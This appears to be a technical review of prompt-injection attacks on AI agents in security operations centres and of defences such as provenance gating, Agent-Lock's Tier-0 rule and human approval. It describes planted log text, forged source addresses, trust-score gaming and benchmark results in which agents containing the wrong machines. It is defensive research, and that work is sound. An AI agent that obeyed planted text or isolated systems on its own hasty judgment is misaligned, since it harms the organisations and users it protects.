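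Manivannan and Alharthi's design separates the fields that the cloud provider generates from those that the client supplies. The prototype uses this distinction only to group events into sessions. It groups them by identity, credential, source address and resource, using only the provider's fields, so planted text can't combine two intruders' activity into one session or divide one intruder's activity between sessions. They also specify that client-supplied text should be shortened, escaped, marked off and accompanied by an instruction to treat it as data, but they say that they haven't implemented this and that nobody should deploy the system without it.

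Even the full specification would be weaker than a dual-LLM design, because the model that writes the report would still read attacker-written text. The specification resembles Pandey and Bhujang's tagged prompt, which did not protect most summaries from text that imitated the structure of a log.

The evaluation covered ten scenarios, including listing, downloading and deleting files. The system fully reconstructed nine, in four to five minutes each. The evaluation had no comparison system or independent scoring. None of the listed scenario types involves planted text, so the results don't measure resistance to injection. The paper also reports that every statement in the system's reports could be traced to something it had observed. That check guards against the model inventing facts, but a false claim in a file name would pass because the system did observe the file name.

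The one-way rule nevertheless suits a decoy well. Any contact with a decoy is suspicious, so the trusted fields alone justify a high severity, and there are few harmless alerts that the text could help dismiss. The model's reading of the text could add detail to the report without affecting whether an analyst sees it.

### Split agents that approve access requests

ConductorOne, whose software manages access to organisations' systems, has applied the split to a product. According to its undated engineering post, *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection*, privileged agents approve, deny or reassign access requests but never see what the requester wrote. Several quarantined agents read that text, each with one narrow task and no access to the platform's database or tools.

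The company labels its own code and administrator-approved settings as high trust, and everything else as low trust, including users' stated reasons, display names and third-party data. A quarantined agent usually turns low-trust text into a value from a fixed list, and sometimes into a short summary. Each privileged agent has a fixed set of tools. Customers can add instructions that narrow what the agent does, such as never approving production access for contractors, but they can't loosen its basic instructions.

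The quarantined agent in ConductorOne's design sends its output to the agent that makes the decision, so ConductorOne's claim that even a fully compromised quarantined agent "has nowhere to go" is true only of its tools. Its summaries are the weak point, because Willison's rule forbids passing free text from the quarantined model to the privileged one, however clean the text looks.

The fixed values have the same limit here as in the shop's alert. In the company's example, a user writes that a request is critical and asks for immediate approval. The quarantined agent drops the demand and reports that the user considers the request urgent. If urgency counts in favour of approval, everyone has a reason to claim it, and the privileged agent can't identify false claims. Letting the stated reason count only against a request would prevent this, but a legitimate emergency would then need support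 from a person or a trusted record, such as an open incident ticket.

ConductorOne logs every decision and sends failed tasks to a person, but the post contains no measurements, such as an attack success rate, a count of wrong approvals or a comparison with a single agent.

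## Tying each containment action to a trusted field

An attacker who cannot break into a server may still take it offline by persuading the defender's agent to isolate it. In LevelBlue's Windows test, text planted in a failed login was meant to get a payroll workstation blamed in the summary. LevelBlue imagined an analyst investigating that workstation while the real attack continued elsewhere. An agent with permission to isolate machines could cut the workstation off, which would stop the payroll.

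### How often agents contain the wrong target

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measures this kind of error in a simulator where one model attacks and another defends. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to a second machine, opens data and tries to smuggle it out. It has some choice within each stage, and the attack advances unless the defender contains it. The defender has 15 steps to search logs, fetch emails and alerts, and act. Its three containment tools isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. Containment scores depend only on the actions the defender executes, not on what it writes in its report.

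Each piece of evidence is labeled with its source and a trust level: untrusted, corroborated or verified. Every scenario also contains planted text. Some of it is a crude override, some imitates security material such as an advisory or log entry, and some spreads an instruction over several steps or languages.

Barnes first tested four models, then extended the comparison to eight in a blog post, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). Each model played 40 episodes:

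| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Containment actions preceded by trusted evidence | Episodes with a value copied from imitated security material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 15% |
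| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 35.2% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 26.7% | 25% |

GPT-5.2 took containment action in every episode. Its false-positive rate of 82.5% is the share of episodes with at least one wrong action (33 of 40), not the share of actions that were wrong. Barnes also reports 0.43 wrong actions for each correct one, so GPT-5.2 was right about twice as often as it was wrong. The blog post therefore goes too far in claiming that such an agent creates more incidents than it resolves. It also describes the errors as action in episodes the models should have left alone, but every episode contains a real attack.

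Barnes reports 40 episodes but lists only 20 evaluation scenarios at the difficulty he tested, so each scenario may have run twice, which would make the sample smaller than it looks. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026) also reports unequal reasoning settings. Kimi K2.5 reasoned before answering by default, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 used no reasoning. Opus might do better with reasoning turned on.

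### Planted text or haste

Barnes's results don't establish that planted text tricks these agents into containing legitimate targets, because every scenario includes planted text and there is no clean run to compare with. Promptfoo's *Agent Over-Trigger Containment*, an entry in a database of model vulnerabilities, nevertheless attributes the mistaken containment to planted text.

His measure of copying sets a rough limit on how many wrong containments could involve copied values. It counts episodes in which the agent calls a tool with a value, such as a domain name, taken from planted text. GPT-5.2 did this in 25% of episodes with imitated security material, in 7% with the most complex texts, and never with crude overrides. Even if those episodes never overlapped, they would total about 13 of 40, so GPT-5.2 copied nothing in at least 20 of its 33 episodes with a wrong containment. For Opus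 4.6, which copied most often, the same calculation gives at least 12 of 39. Planted text may still have contributed to some of these, because a false advisory could have led the agent to act sooner without supplying the name of a target.

Barnes thinks the agents act from habit before they have checked. GPT-5.2 made its first containment at step 4 on average, usually before the attacker had reached the second machine. Across episodes, it kept isolating that second machine and blocking harmless billing and personnel domains. The repetition supports his view, because a model reacting to planted text should vary its targets with the text. Some of these errors are debatable, though, since many responders would defend isolating a machine an intruder is about to enter. The prompt also listed every containment tool with an example of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Haste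 probably explains more of GPT-5.2's errors than injection does, but settling this would require a run without planted text.

Checking trusted evidence first did not prevent wrong containment. Sonnet 4.6 fetched trusted evidence about the target before 72.2% of its containment actions, the highest share of any model, yet it took at least one wrong containment action in 92.5% of episodes. The measure counts only whether the agent fetched the evidence, so an agent that reads a clean report on a server and then isolates the server still gets full credit. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, investigated without containing anything in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the final stage in all 15. OpenSec's reward does not penalize this.

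Barnes noticed during development that models were less willing to act when the evidence lacked realistic source and trust labels. He gives no figures, but if labels make a model more confident, showing them to the model is a poor safeguard. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) favours code outside the model that checks where each item came from and denies any action whose origin it can't establish. It rejects the alternative of showing the model those origins and asking it to refuse actions based on untrusted items.

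### Actuator hijacking

In a 2026 paper, Nguyen applies such a check to a SOC. Nguyen uses the term "actuator hijacking" for an attack in which text in a log leads an autonomous SOC to take a harmful privileged action. The actuator is the component that carries out the decision, such as a firewall that blocks an address. The attacker only needs to cause logged activity on a machine the SOC monitors, and doesn't need access to the SOC itself. The demonstration used a deployed detection-and-response system in which a model read the logs and its decisions went to the firewall without human approval.

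The paper's abstract names five categories of attack. Judging by the names, they cover the following:

- Detection suppression hides real malicious activity.
- Adversarial enforcement, or self-inflicted denial of service, is another name for false containment.
- Blast-radius leverage makes an action affect more than it should, for instance a whole range of addresses instead of one.
- Incident-integrity manipulation corrupts the record of what happened.
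- Context bleed carries text from one incident into the decision about another.

Nguyen's defence, provenance-bound actuator gating, requires every argument of every privileged action to come from a trusted parsed field that carries a record of its origin. Arguments can't come from the model's free text, because log content may have influenced that text.

This is stricter than the format check that many systems already have. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed list of operations like the one McKerchar describes. The list has six kinds of action, such as blocking an address or killing a process. Code checks that the model's argument has the right form, which stops an attacker from inserting a command into it. Koutidis and colleagues also credit the check with stopping attacks that turn the agent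 against a harmless machine, but a check of form can't distinguish a harmless machine's address from any other.

Koutidis and colleagues' live test shows that a format check can catch a target taken from the wrong field, but not an approved action that is the wrong response. From 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions, none of which ran because the system was set to require human approval. Thirty-six were correct proposals to block the address behind a password-guessing attack. One proposal to kill a process took its target from the wrong field, and Koutidis and colleagues report that the check would have rejected it. The other four came from a scenario about a misused account, where the model proposed blocking the most prominent address in the log instead of disabling the account. Koutidis and colleagues count these four as contained because blocking is on the approved list, but that also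 means the list would not have stopped them.

### What eight scenarios can establish

Nguyen tested eight scenarios from four of the five categories. Attackers hijacked the system in three scenarios without the defence and in none with the full defence. In one of the three, the system blocked the network gateway, the device that connects the network to other networks.

If the eight were a random sample of attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the undefended rate would run from about 9% to 76%. The interval for the defended rate would run from 0 to about 37%. Five of the scenarios failed even without the defence, so only three gave it anything to stop. Had the defence done nothing and three results merely changed from one run to the next, all three would still have changed in its favour one time in eight:

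(1/2)³ = 12.5%

Because the gate is ordinary code, these intervals are little evidence of whether it follows its rule. They are relevant to how many other attacks might satisfy the rule and still do harm, but we can't determine that from eight scenarios on one model in one deployment. Nguyen acknowledges testing only one model in one deployment.

The abstract also doesn't include the number of legitimate actions the gate allowed, and a gate that blocked everything would score zero out of eight too. Because the count covers hijacks that remained "post-enforcement", the model may still have been fooled in some of the defended runs, with the gate blocking the actions the model proposed.

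### One block traced through the check

The online shop's alert can show how the rule would work. The stranger's address is 203.0.113.44, and the agent can block addresses.

1. The firewall writes its record, and the SIEM's decoder, the code that splits a raw log line into named fields, puts the visitor's address into "source address". It notes which record and field the value came from.
2. The model reads the alert and proposes to block an address.
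3. Ordinary code looks up the source address in the stored record and compares it with the proposal.
4. If they match, the firewall blocks the address. If not, the code refuses and sends the proposal to an analyst.

Suppose the User-Agent string falsely gives the shop's network gateway, 192.0.2.1, as the source of the attack. If this misleads the model into proposing to block the gateway, the proposal passes the format check because 192.0.2.1 is a valid address. The provenance check rejects it because the address appears only in the User-Agent text, not in a trusted field.

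But Nguyen's rule, as the abstract words it, doesn't specify which trusted field an argument must come from. The alert may also record the address of the shop's own web server, which the defender's equipment supplied and no stranger can change. If the planted text names that server, the result depends on how strictly the code applies the rule:

| Address the model proposes to block | Where the alert contains it | Any trusted field will do | Only the source address will do |
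|---|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.44, the stranger | Source address | Allowed | Allowed |
| 192.0.2.1, the gateway | User-Agent only | Refused | Refused |
| 198.51.100.10, the shop's server | Server address and User-Agent | Allowed | Refused |

The gate therefore has to check the value's role as well as its origin. It must also use only the alert under review. Otherwise, text in one alert could cause the model to block the source address of another, and the gate would accept that address as a genuine source. In the safest version, the model can only output a request to block "the source of this alert", and code fills in the address.

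*AGATE* (2026), a defence for agents in general, follows the same principle. Without using a model, it traces the values in each action back to the observations they came from and separately checks whether the operator has authorised the action.

The defender also has to trust the decoder. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) rates the SIEM as only semi-trusted because it processes raw logs and outside threat-intelligence feeds. Some of those feeds accept submissions from the public, so an attacker could report a harmless address as malicious. The report would arrive already parsed, in a field named something like "malicious address", and a gate that trusts every parsed field would accept it.

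### Correctly parsed and still wrong

A correctly parsed value matches what the record contains, but it may not identify the machine that carried out the attack. The threat model in *NLLog* (2026), a system for finding anomalies in logs, assumes that nobody has tampered with the logging but that the attacker can choose variable values such as addresses and file names.

The failed Windows login is an example, because in logins that use the older NTLM protocol, the connecting machine reports its own workstation name. LevelBlue's consultant used planted instructions to get the payroll workstation blamed, but an attacker could simply report that workstation's name. The log would record the name as reported, the decoder would put it in the right field, and a gate that relies on that field would let the agent isolate the payroll workstation, even if the model read everything correctly.

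Source addresses have the same weakness when the sender doesn't need a reply. Most DNS queries travel over UDP, a protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection, so a sender on a network that doesn't filter outgoing traffic can put any source address on them. Suppose the shop has a rule against floods of DNS queries, and an attacker sends one under its payment provider's address. The gate finds that address in the source field and allows the block, and the shop can no longer take payments. To do the same with web requests, the attacker would need a site that accepts the forwarding header from anyone.

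*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) measured a similar failure in a different gate, which hides dangerous tools until a trusted variable authorises them. Planted instructions never succeeded when attackers couldn't write to that variable. In 240 trials where attackers could write to it, the success rate rose to 25%, the same as for a comparison method that didn't account for risk.

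An accurately logged address can also be the wrong one to block. A mobile network may put thousands of customers behind one address, so blocking an attacker there blocks all of them. Worse, if the shop's web server sits behind a proxy and logs the address that connects to it, every visitor seems to come from the proxy. An agent responding to a real attack could then block the proxy and make the shop unreachable for everyone.

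Nguyen's abstract doesn't explain how the gateway's address got into the block command. If it came from planted text, the provenance rule would have stopped it. If the gateway had put its own address on incoming traffic, as some do, the address would have been in the source field, and some other part of the full defence must have refused the block.

The rule also leaves the model to decide whether to act. In OpenSec, it would have stopped GPT-5.2 from acting on names found only in planted text, but probably not from isolating a real machine that appears in trusted logs. Most of the episodes with a wrong containment would probably still have had one.

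In other cases, the rule prevents correct actions. The SOC should often block the domain in a phishing link, but that domain appears only in an email the attacker wrote. Copying the link into a separate field with a parser doesn't make it trustworthy. The address of an attacker's server in a captured script has the same problem. A SOC that applies the rule strictly has to send these blocks to a person, which delays them even when the phishing email has reached a thousand employees.

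Some of the misses have partial remedies. The decoder can keep the address of the actual connection separate from any address in a header, and the gate can accept only the connection's address. For protocols that set up a connection, the gate can require a completed setup, which rules out most forged addresses. A second sensor helps only if it observed the traffic independently. Mistaken blocks do less damage if they expire after an hour. Koutidis and colleagues limit how many actions the system takes per cycle and how soon the same rule can act on the same target again, which would slow an attacker who forges one address after another.

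None of these checks can detect that 198.51.100.77 belongs to the payment provider, or that blocking it would do more harm than the attack. That information has to come from the defender's own records of which systems matter.

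## Agent-Lock: a policy layer that does not rely on the log

Agent-Lock checks every proposed action against the defender's own records before the action runs. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, a paper for a February 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, treats the agent as an untrusted proposer. The model can suggest any action, and ordinary code allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends the same approach and calls the model an "untrusted planner".

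The code applies regardless of why the model proposed an action, so it covers mistakes as well as attacks. In one of Addington's examples, which involves no attacker, the agent mistakes heavy activity on a domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network, for cryptocurrency mining. It shuts the server down, and nobody in the company can log in.

### From a log entry to an allowed action

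Agent-Lock works in three stages:

1. **Cleaning and labelling.** Code removes or escapes text that looks like an instruction from fields such as the User-Agent, and labels each field with its source. Rewording can defeat the removal, as with any keyword scrubber, but the next stage can act on the labels.
2. **Checking the action.** The model has to fill in a form with the type of action, the target, a justification, a way to undo the action and a list of evidence. Code looks up the target in the asset register, which gives each machine an owner and a tier from 0 (most critical) to 3. It also consults the records of user accounts, approved changes and maintenance windows. A high-impact action needs evidence from a source whose trust score is above a threshold.
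3. **Limiting sequences.** Each machine and account has a budget of disruptive actions per period. A fourth medium-risk action within a minute goes to a person. Code also blocks any sequence that it predicts would cut the SOC off from its log collectors or login services.

The third stage catches harm that comes only from actions combined. Suppose the online shop has two log collectors, both rated Tier-1. The SOC still has a working feed if either one is isolated, but not if both are, so the code has to block the second isolation even though it would have allowed that action on its own.

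The limit of three medium-risk actions a minute still allows 180 an hour, so the budgets have to stop a series of actions slow enough to stay within that limit. An attacker could also exploit the budgets by setting off obvious incidents until the agent has used up its allowance, then starting the real attack.

### The Tier-0 rule

Agent-Lock's strongest guarantee comes from one rule:

```
block if   action is disruptive (isolate, shut down, revoke a user, change access rules)
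     and   the asset register lists the target as Tier-0
```

An action runs only if the code allows it, and the code never allows a disruptive action on a Tier-0 asset. The rule reads only the proposed action and the register. Planted text can change what the model proposes, but it can't change the register or the rule, so it can't get a disruptive action on a Tier-0 asset through to the tools.

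Addington makes three assumptions. The first is that the Tier-0 labels are correct, with any machine missing from the register treated as Tier-0. The second is that the tools do exactly what the action describes. The third is that the attacker can manipulate at most one log record per decision and can't alter the register or Agent-Lock's code.

The limit of one log record would be a serious restriction, since the stranger in the shop's example sent 37 requests. But this rule doesn't need it. Let L be everything the model reads, M(L) the action it then proposes, and R the register:

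verdict = V(M(L), R)

M(L) is an action whatever L contains, and V blocks every disruptive action on a Tier-0 target, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker wrote every record in L. *Agentic Security* (2026) makes the same argument for agents that test systems for weaknesses. A check outside the model holds even when an attacker fully controls the model, because the model can only propose actions, and each must pass the check. The one-record limit may still matter elsewhere in Agent-Lock, for instance if several forged records appear to support each other.

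### What the rule lets through and what it blocks by mistake

The rule looks at an action's type and target. Here is how it would treat five proposals in the shop's network:

| Proposed action | What the rule finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the gateway | Tier-0 | Blocked |
| Isolate an office laptop | Tier-3 | Passes to the other checks |
| Isolate a device missing from the register | Treated as Tier-0 | Blocked |
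| Kill the login process on a domain controller | Action type not on the list | Passes to the other checks |
| Block the payment provider's address | Action type not on the list | Passes to the other checks |

The last two could do as much harm as isolating a server. Addington gives the list of disruptive actions as examples, so a SOC can extend it. Adding address blocks would create a new problem, though, because attackers' addresses aren't in the asset register either. If every missing address counted as Tier-0, the agent could never block an attacker. The shop would need a separate list of outside addresses that the agent must not block, including the payment provider's. The sample code in the paper's appendix covers fewer actions than the proof. It stops only isolation and shutdown, so a SOC that copied it wouldn't get the full guarantee.

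The hardest assumption to meet is that the labels are correct. Forrester's *“CMDB” Is Dead* says that organisations fill these registers, known as configuration management databases, with stale data that their own engineers ignore. BetaNews' *Poor data quality is hindering AI adoption* reports a survey by the software vendor Device42 in which 58% of IT leaders lacked confidence in their view of their own infrastructure. Agent-Lock's default helps with machines missing from the register but not with wrong labels, such as the old Tier-3 entry for a test server that now runs the shop's payments. Even after someone corrects a label, the agent could act on the old one for almost two hours, because the prototype copies the register hourly and caches each label for up to an hour.

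The other registers may be easier for an attacker to reach. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* lists tickets and runbooks among the texts that attackers can influence. Evidence that a change was approved should come from the field that records the approver, never from ticket text claiming approval.

Treating unknown machines as critical also protects the attacker's machines, because the agent is not allowed to isolate a laptop that an intruder connects to the network. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) describes the opposite choice in Microsoft's Defender, which automatically contains addresses linked to undiscovered devices because attackers often work from them.

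The rule is also harmful when a Tier-0 machine really is compromised. According to Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025), attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and in more than 35% of cases a domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware. Microsoft publishes these figures to promote its own product's approach, which restricts only the functions an attacker is using and leaves logins working. Agent-Lock could permit a narrow action like that if the defender defined it as a separate type. Otherwise, the agent gets an error and nobody is paged, because only an escalation reaches a person in Agent-Lock's published loop. Agent-Lock should probably page someone every time it blocks the isolation of a domain controller.

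### Trust scores that change with results

The second stage also relies on how far the defender trusts the evidence. Agent-Lock keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each combination of source and field, and updates it after an action has run:

new trust = (1 − η) × old trust + η × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the result was good and 0 if it was bad, and η sets how much the latest result counts. Addington leaves η and the threshold open. With η = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8, one bad outcome disqualifies a trusted source, and five good ones qualify a doubtful source:

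```
One bad outcome:     0.90 → 0.72
Five good outcomes:  0.50 → 0.60 → 0.68 → 0.74 → 0.80 → 0.84
```

The fourth step is really 0.795, just short of the threshold.

An attacker could probably earn trust this way, because the score belongs to the field and everyone who writes a User-Agent shares it. Suppose the attacker sends crude attacks from rented addresses and truthfully names the attack tool in the User-Agent. Whenever the agent uses that field as evidence and the action turns out well, the field's score rises. While the score is below the 0.8 threshold, it can rise only through minor actions that don't require trusted evidence, which slows the attacker down. Once it passes the threshold, a lie in the same field can support a disruptive action.

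The attacker then loses little by lying, since two good outcomes raise the score from 0.72 back to 0.82. An attacker who repeats a pattern of three good outcomes and one bad one can continue indefinitely, because the score cycles between 0.83 and 0.66.

Researchers who study trust in networks call this an on-off attack. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) criticises exponential averages, the kind Agent-Lock uses, for letting an attacker's reputation recover quickly. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) recommends that trust fall faster than it rises. If Agent-Lock used η = 0.05 for good outcomes and kept 0.2 for bad ones, a score would need 18 good outcomes instead of five to climb from 0.50 past the threshold, and seven instead of two to recover from 0.72. A patient attacker could still manage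 that. Capping the score below the threshold for every field that outsiders can write would be simpler and safer.

Addington proves that learning can't weaken the Tier-0 rule, because the rule doesn't use the scores. He also shows that a bad outcome can only shrink the set of other actions the agent may take, but this result doesn't cover good outcomes, which enlarge the set.

Attackers might prefer to destroy trust in a sensor. If forged DNS queries lead the agent to block the shop's payment provider, the bad outcome lowers the network sensor's trust score from 0.90 to 0.72, even though the sensor logged the queries correctly. The agent then can't use that sensor to justify containment when the real attack starts.

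A more basic weakness of the sample code is that it takes the source's name from the form the model filled in. A misled model could attribute a claim from the User-Agent to the endpoint sensor, and the code would look up the sensor's score. The form also asks for the log entry behind each piece of evidence, so the code could fetch that entry and check where the claim came from, much as Nguyen's gate does for an action's arguments.

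### Fifty synthetic incidents

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 invented incidents, each run five times. He took network traffic from Bot-IoT, a public dataset of botnet attacks, and wrapped it in records that look like SIEM entries. Twenty incidents were clear threats, 15 were unusual but not dangerous, and 15 were adversarial. Ten of the adversarial incidents contained planted text, and five had forged logs that blamed the defender's own machines. He compared Agent-Lock with a baseline of GPT-4 with no protection and a second version that checked only that the form was valid.

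| Measure | No protection | Form check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear threats fixed correctly | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmful or wrong actions, unusual but not dangerous | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmful or wrong actions, adversarial | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Valid actions rejected | – | – | 6% |

The 6% looks acceptable. It would be six of 100 runs, and those six must involve at least two of the 20 threats. The checks added 54 milliseconds on average, which is negligible next to the two to five seconds the model took to answer.

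The violation rates are harder to accept as printed. Fifteen adversarial incidents run five times each make 75 runs, and no whole number of violations gives 22%, because 16 would round to 21% and 17 to 23%. The rates of 18%, 14% and 10% are also impossible with 75 runs.

Addington may have divided by all 50 incidents. The four rates would then correspond to 11, 9, 7 and 5 incidents, all whole numbers, and the unprotected agent would have failed in 11 of the 15 adversarial ones, or 73%. This would also fit a separate test, in which planted text succeeded in eight of ten incidents with the check on evidence sources switched off. If the 22% were instead a share of the adversarial runs, planted text could have succeeded at most a third of the time against the unprotected agent, and Agent-Lock without that one check would have been far worse than no protection. The paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy,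 but if Addington did divide by 50, Agent-Lock did more good than the table suggests.

Although the observed rate was zero, the true rate could be as high as about 5% if all 75 runs were independent, or 22% if repeated runs of an incident always agreed. The Tier-0 rule's guarantee comes from the code, not from this result, but the checks on less critical machines depend on it.

Addington states that the experiments measured only the second stage. They did not test how well the scrubbing works, whether the sequence limits stop a series of small actions, or what happens to trust scores over months. He plans to add reconstructions of real incidents and longer sequences.

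### An agent persuaded to do nothing

Like other action gates, Agent-Lock has nothing to block when an agent accepts a false "benign" verdict, as in the suppression attacks that Pandey and Bhujang measured. Its test couldn't reveal this gap because only harmful or wrong actions that the agent carried out counted as violations. An agent that ignored all 15 adversarial incidents would also have had a 0% violation rate.

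A SOC could narrow the gap by requiring trusted evidence before the agent can close an alert, as it could with CaMeL's labels. It could also use a timer to send any alert the agent has left undecided to a person. Both measures add to the analysts' queue, as does every escalation from Agent-Lock.

### Human approval

Most designs for autonomous SOCs end with human review. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which trains a separate program to choose containment actions, relies on human approval as its last check, and *AgentSOC* (2026) sends high-risk actions to an analyst. Addington objects to having people review everything, because the agent would then only make recommendations. He proposes interrupting people as little as the safety rules allow, but doesn't report how many escalations Agent-Lock produced.

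Analysts have little time for each decision. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts working without breaks to give each alert ten minutes. A vendor sponsored the paper, but the arithmetic is correct for eight-hour shifts.

The best evidence on analysts' errors is a randomised trial at Microsoft. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts sort reported emails, some with the verdicts of Microsoft's agent and some without. He altered a few verdicts to make them wrong:

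| The agent's wrong verdict | Assisted analysts who got it wrong | Unassisted analysts who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a phishing email harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Calls a harmless email phishing | 54% | 48% |

A false "harmless" verdict nearly tripled the number of analysts who missed the attack. Bono found no significant effect for false alarms and concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp them. The trial was too small to be sure of this, because the difference of six percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points. About half the analysts accepted a false alarm whether or not the agent had suggested it, and for approving containment, that rate matters more than the difference.

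Based on the first row, Bono supports letting the agent close emails it judges harmless without analyst review, as Microsoft's product already does, because analysts tend to agree with that verdict anyway. That may be efficient when the agent's mistakes are random. But an attacker who can cause a mistake would benefit much more if analysts never saw the emails, because 54% of the assisted analysts still caught the phishing email.

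People get worse at catching dangerous actions when they approve many in a row. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was promoting that check, which Rehberger later got past, and the testers had none of their own systems at stake. An analyst about to isolate a payroll server would probably be more careful. The decline over a session is still a concern for a SOC, where analysts approve actions all day.

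*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a gate whose reviewer is perfect for the first 25 decisions and then gets steadily worse. Sending every action to that reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the gate sent only the riskiest 64%. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the gate escalated most routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. These results follow from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, and he calls for a human study to test it. Anthropic's testers suggest that even fresh reviewers are far less accurate than he assumed.

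How a request is presented also affects how people review it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that prompts often show a command but not its effect, so users can't make an informed choice. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's SOC and built an assistant with read-only tools. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases, which the researchers credit mainly to evidence that was easy to check, including screenshots of each lookup. The high reuse doesn't show that the analysts would have caught false information planted by an attacker.

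Agent-Lock's form has a flaw because the model writes the justification after reading the log. If the code passes that text on with an escalated action, the reviewer reads the attacker's cover story in the agent's words. Code could instead write the request from trusted records, for instance "Block 198.51.100.77, registered as the payment provider", and show the model's reasons only on demand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. A SOC could then use its own figure instead of Anthropic's or Microsoft's.

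Some decisions can't wait for a reviewer. Microsoft reports that attackers can encrypt thousands of devices within minutes. For those cases, the SOC could approve a few narrow, reversible actions in advance, such as cutting one account off from one server for ten minutes. A person would then decide whether to extend them.
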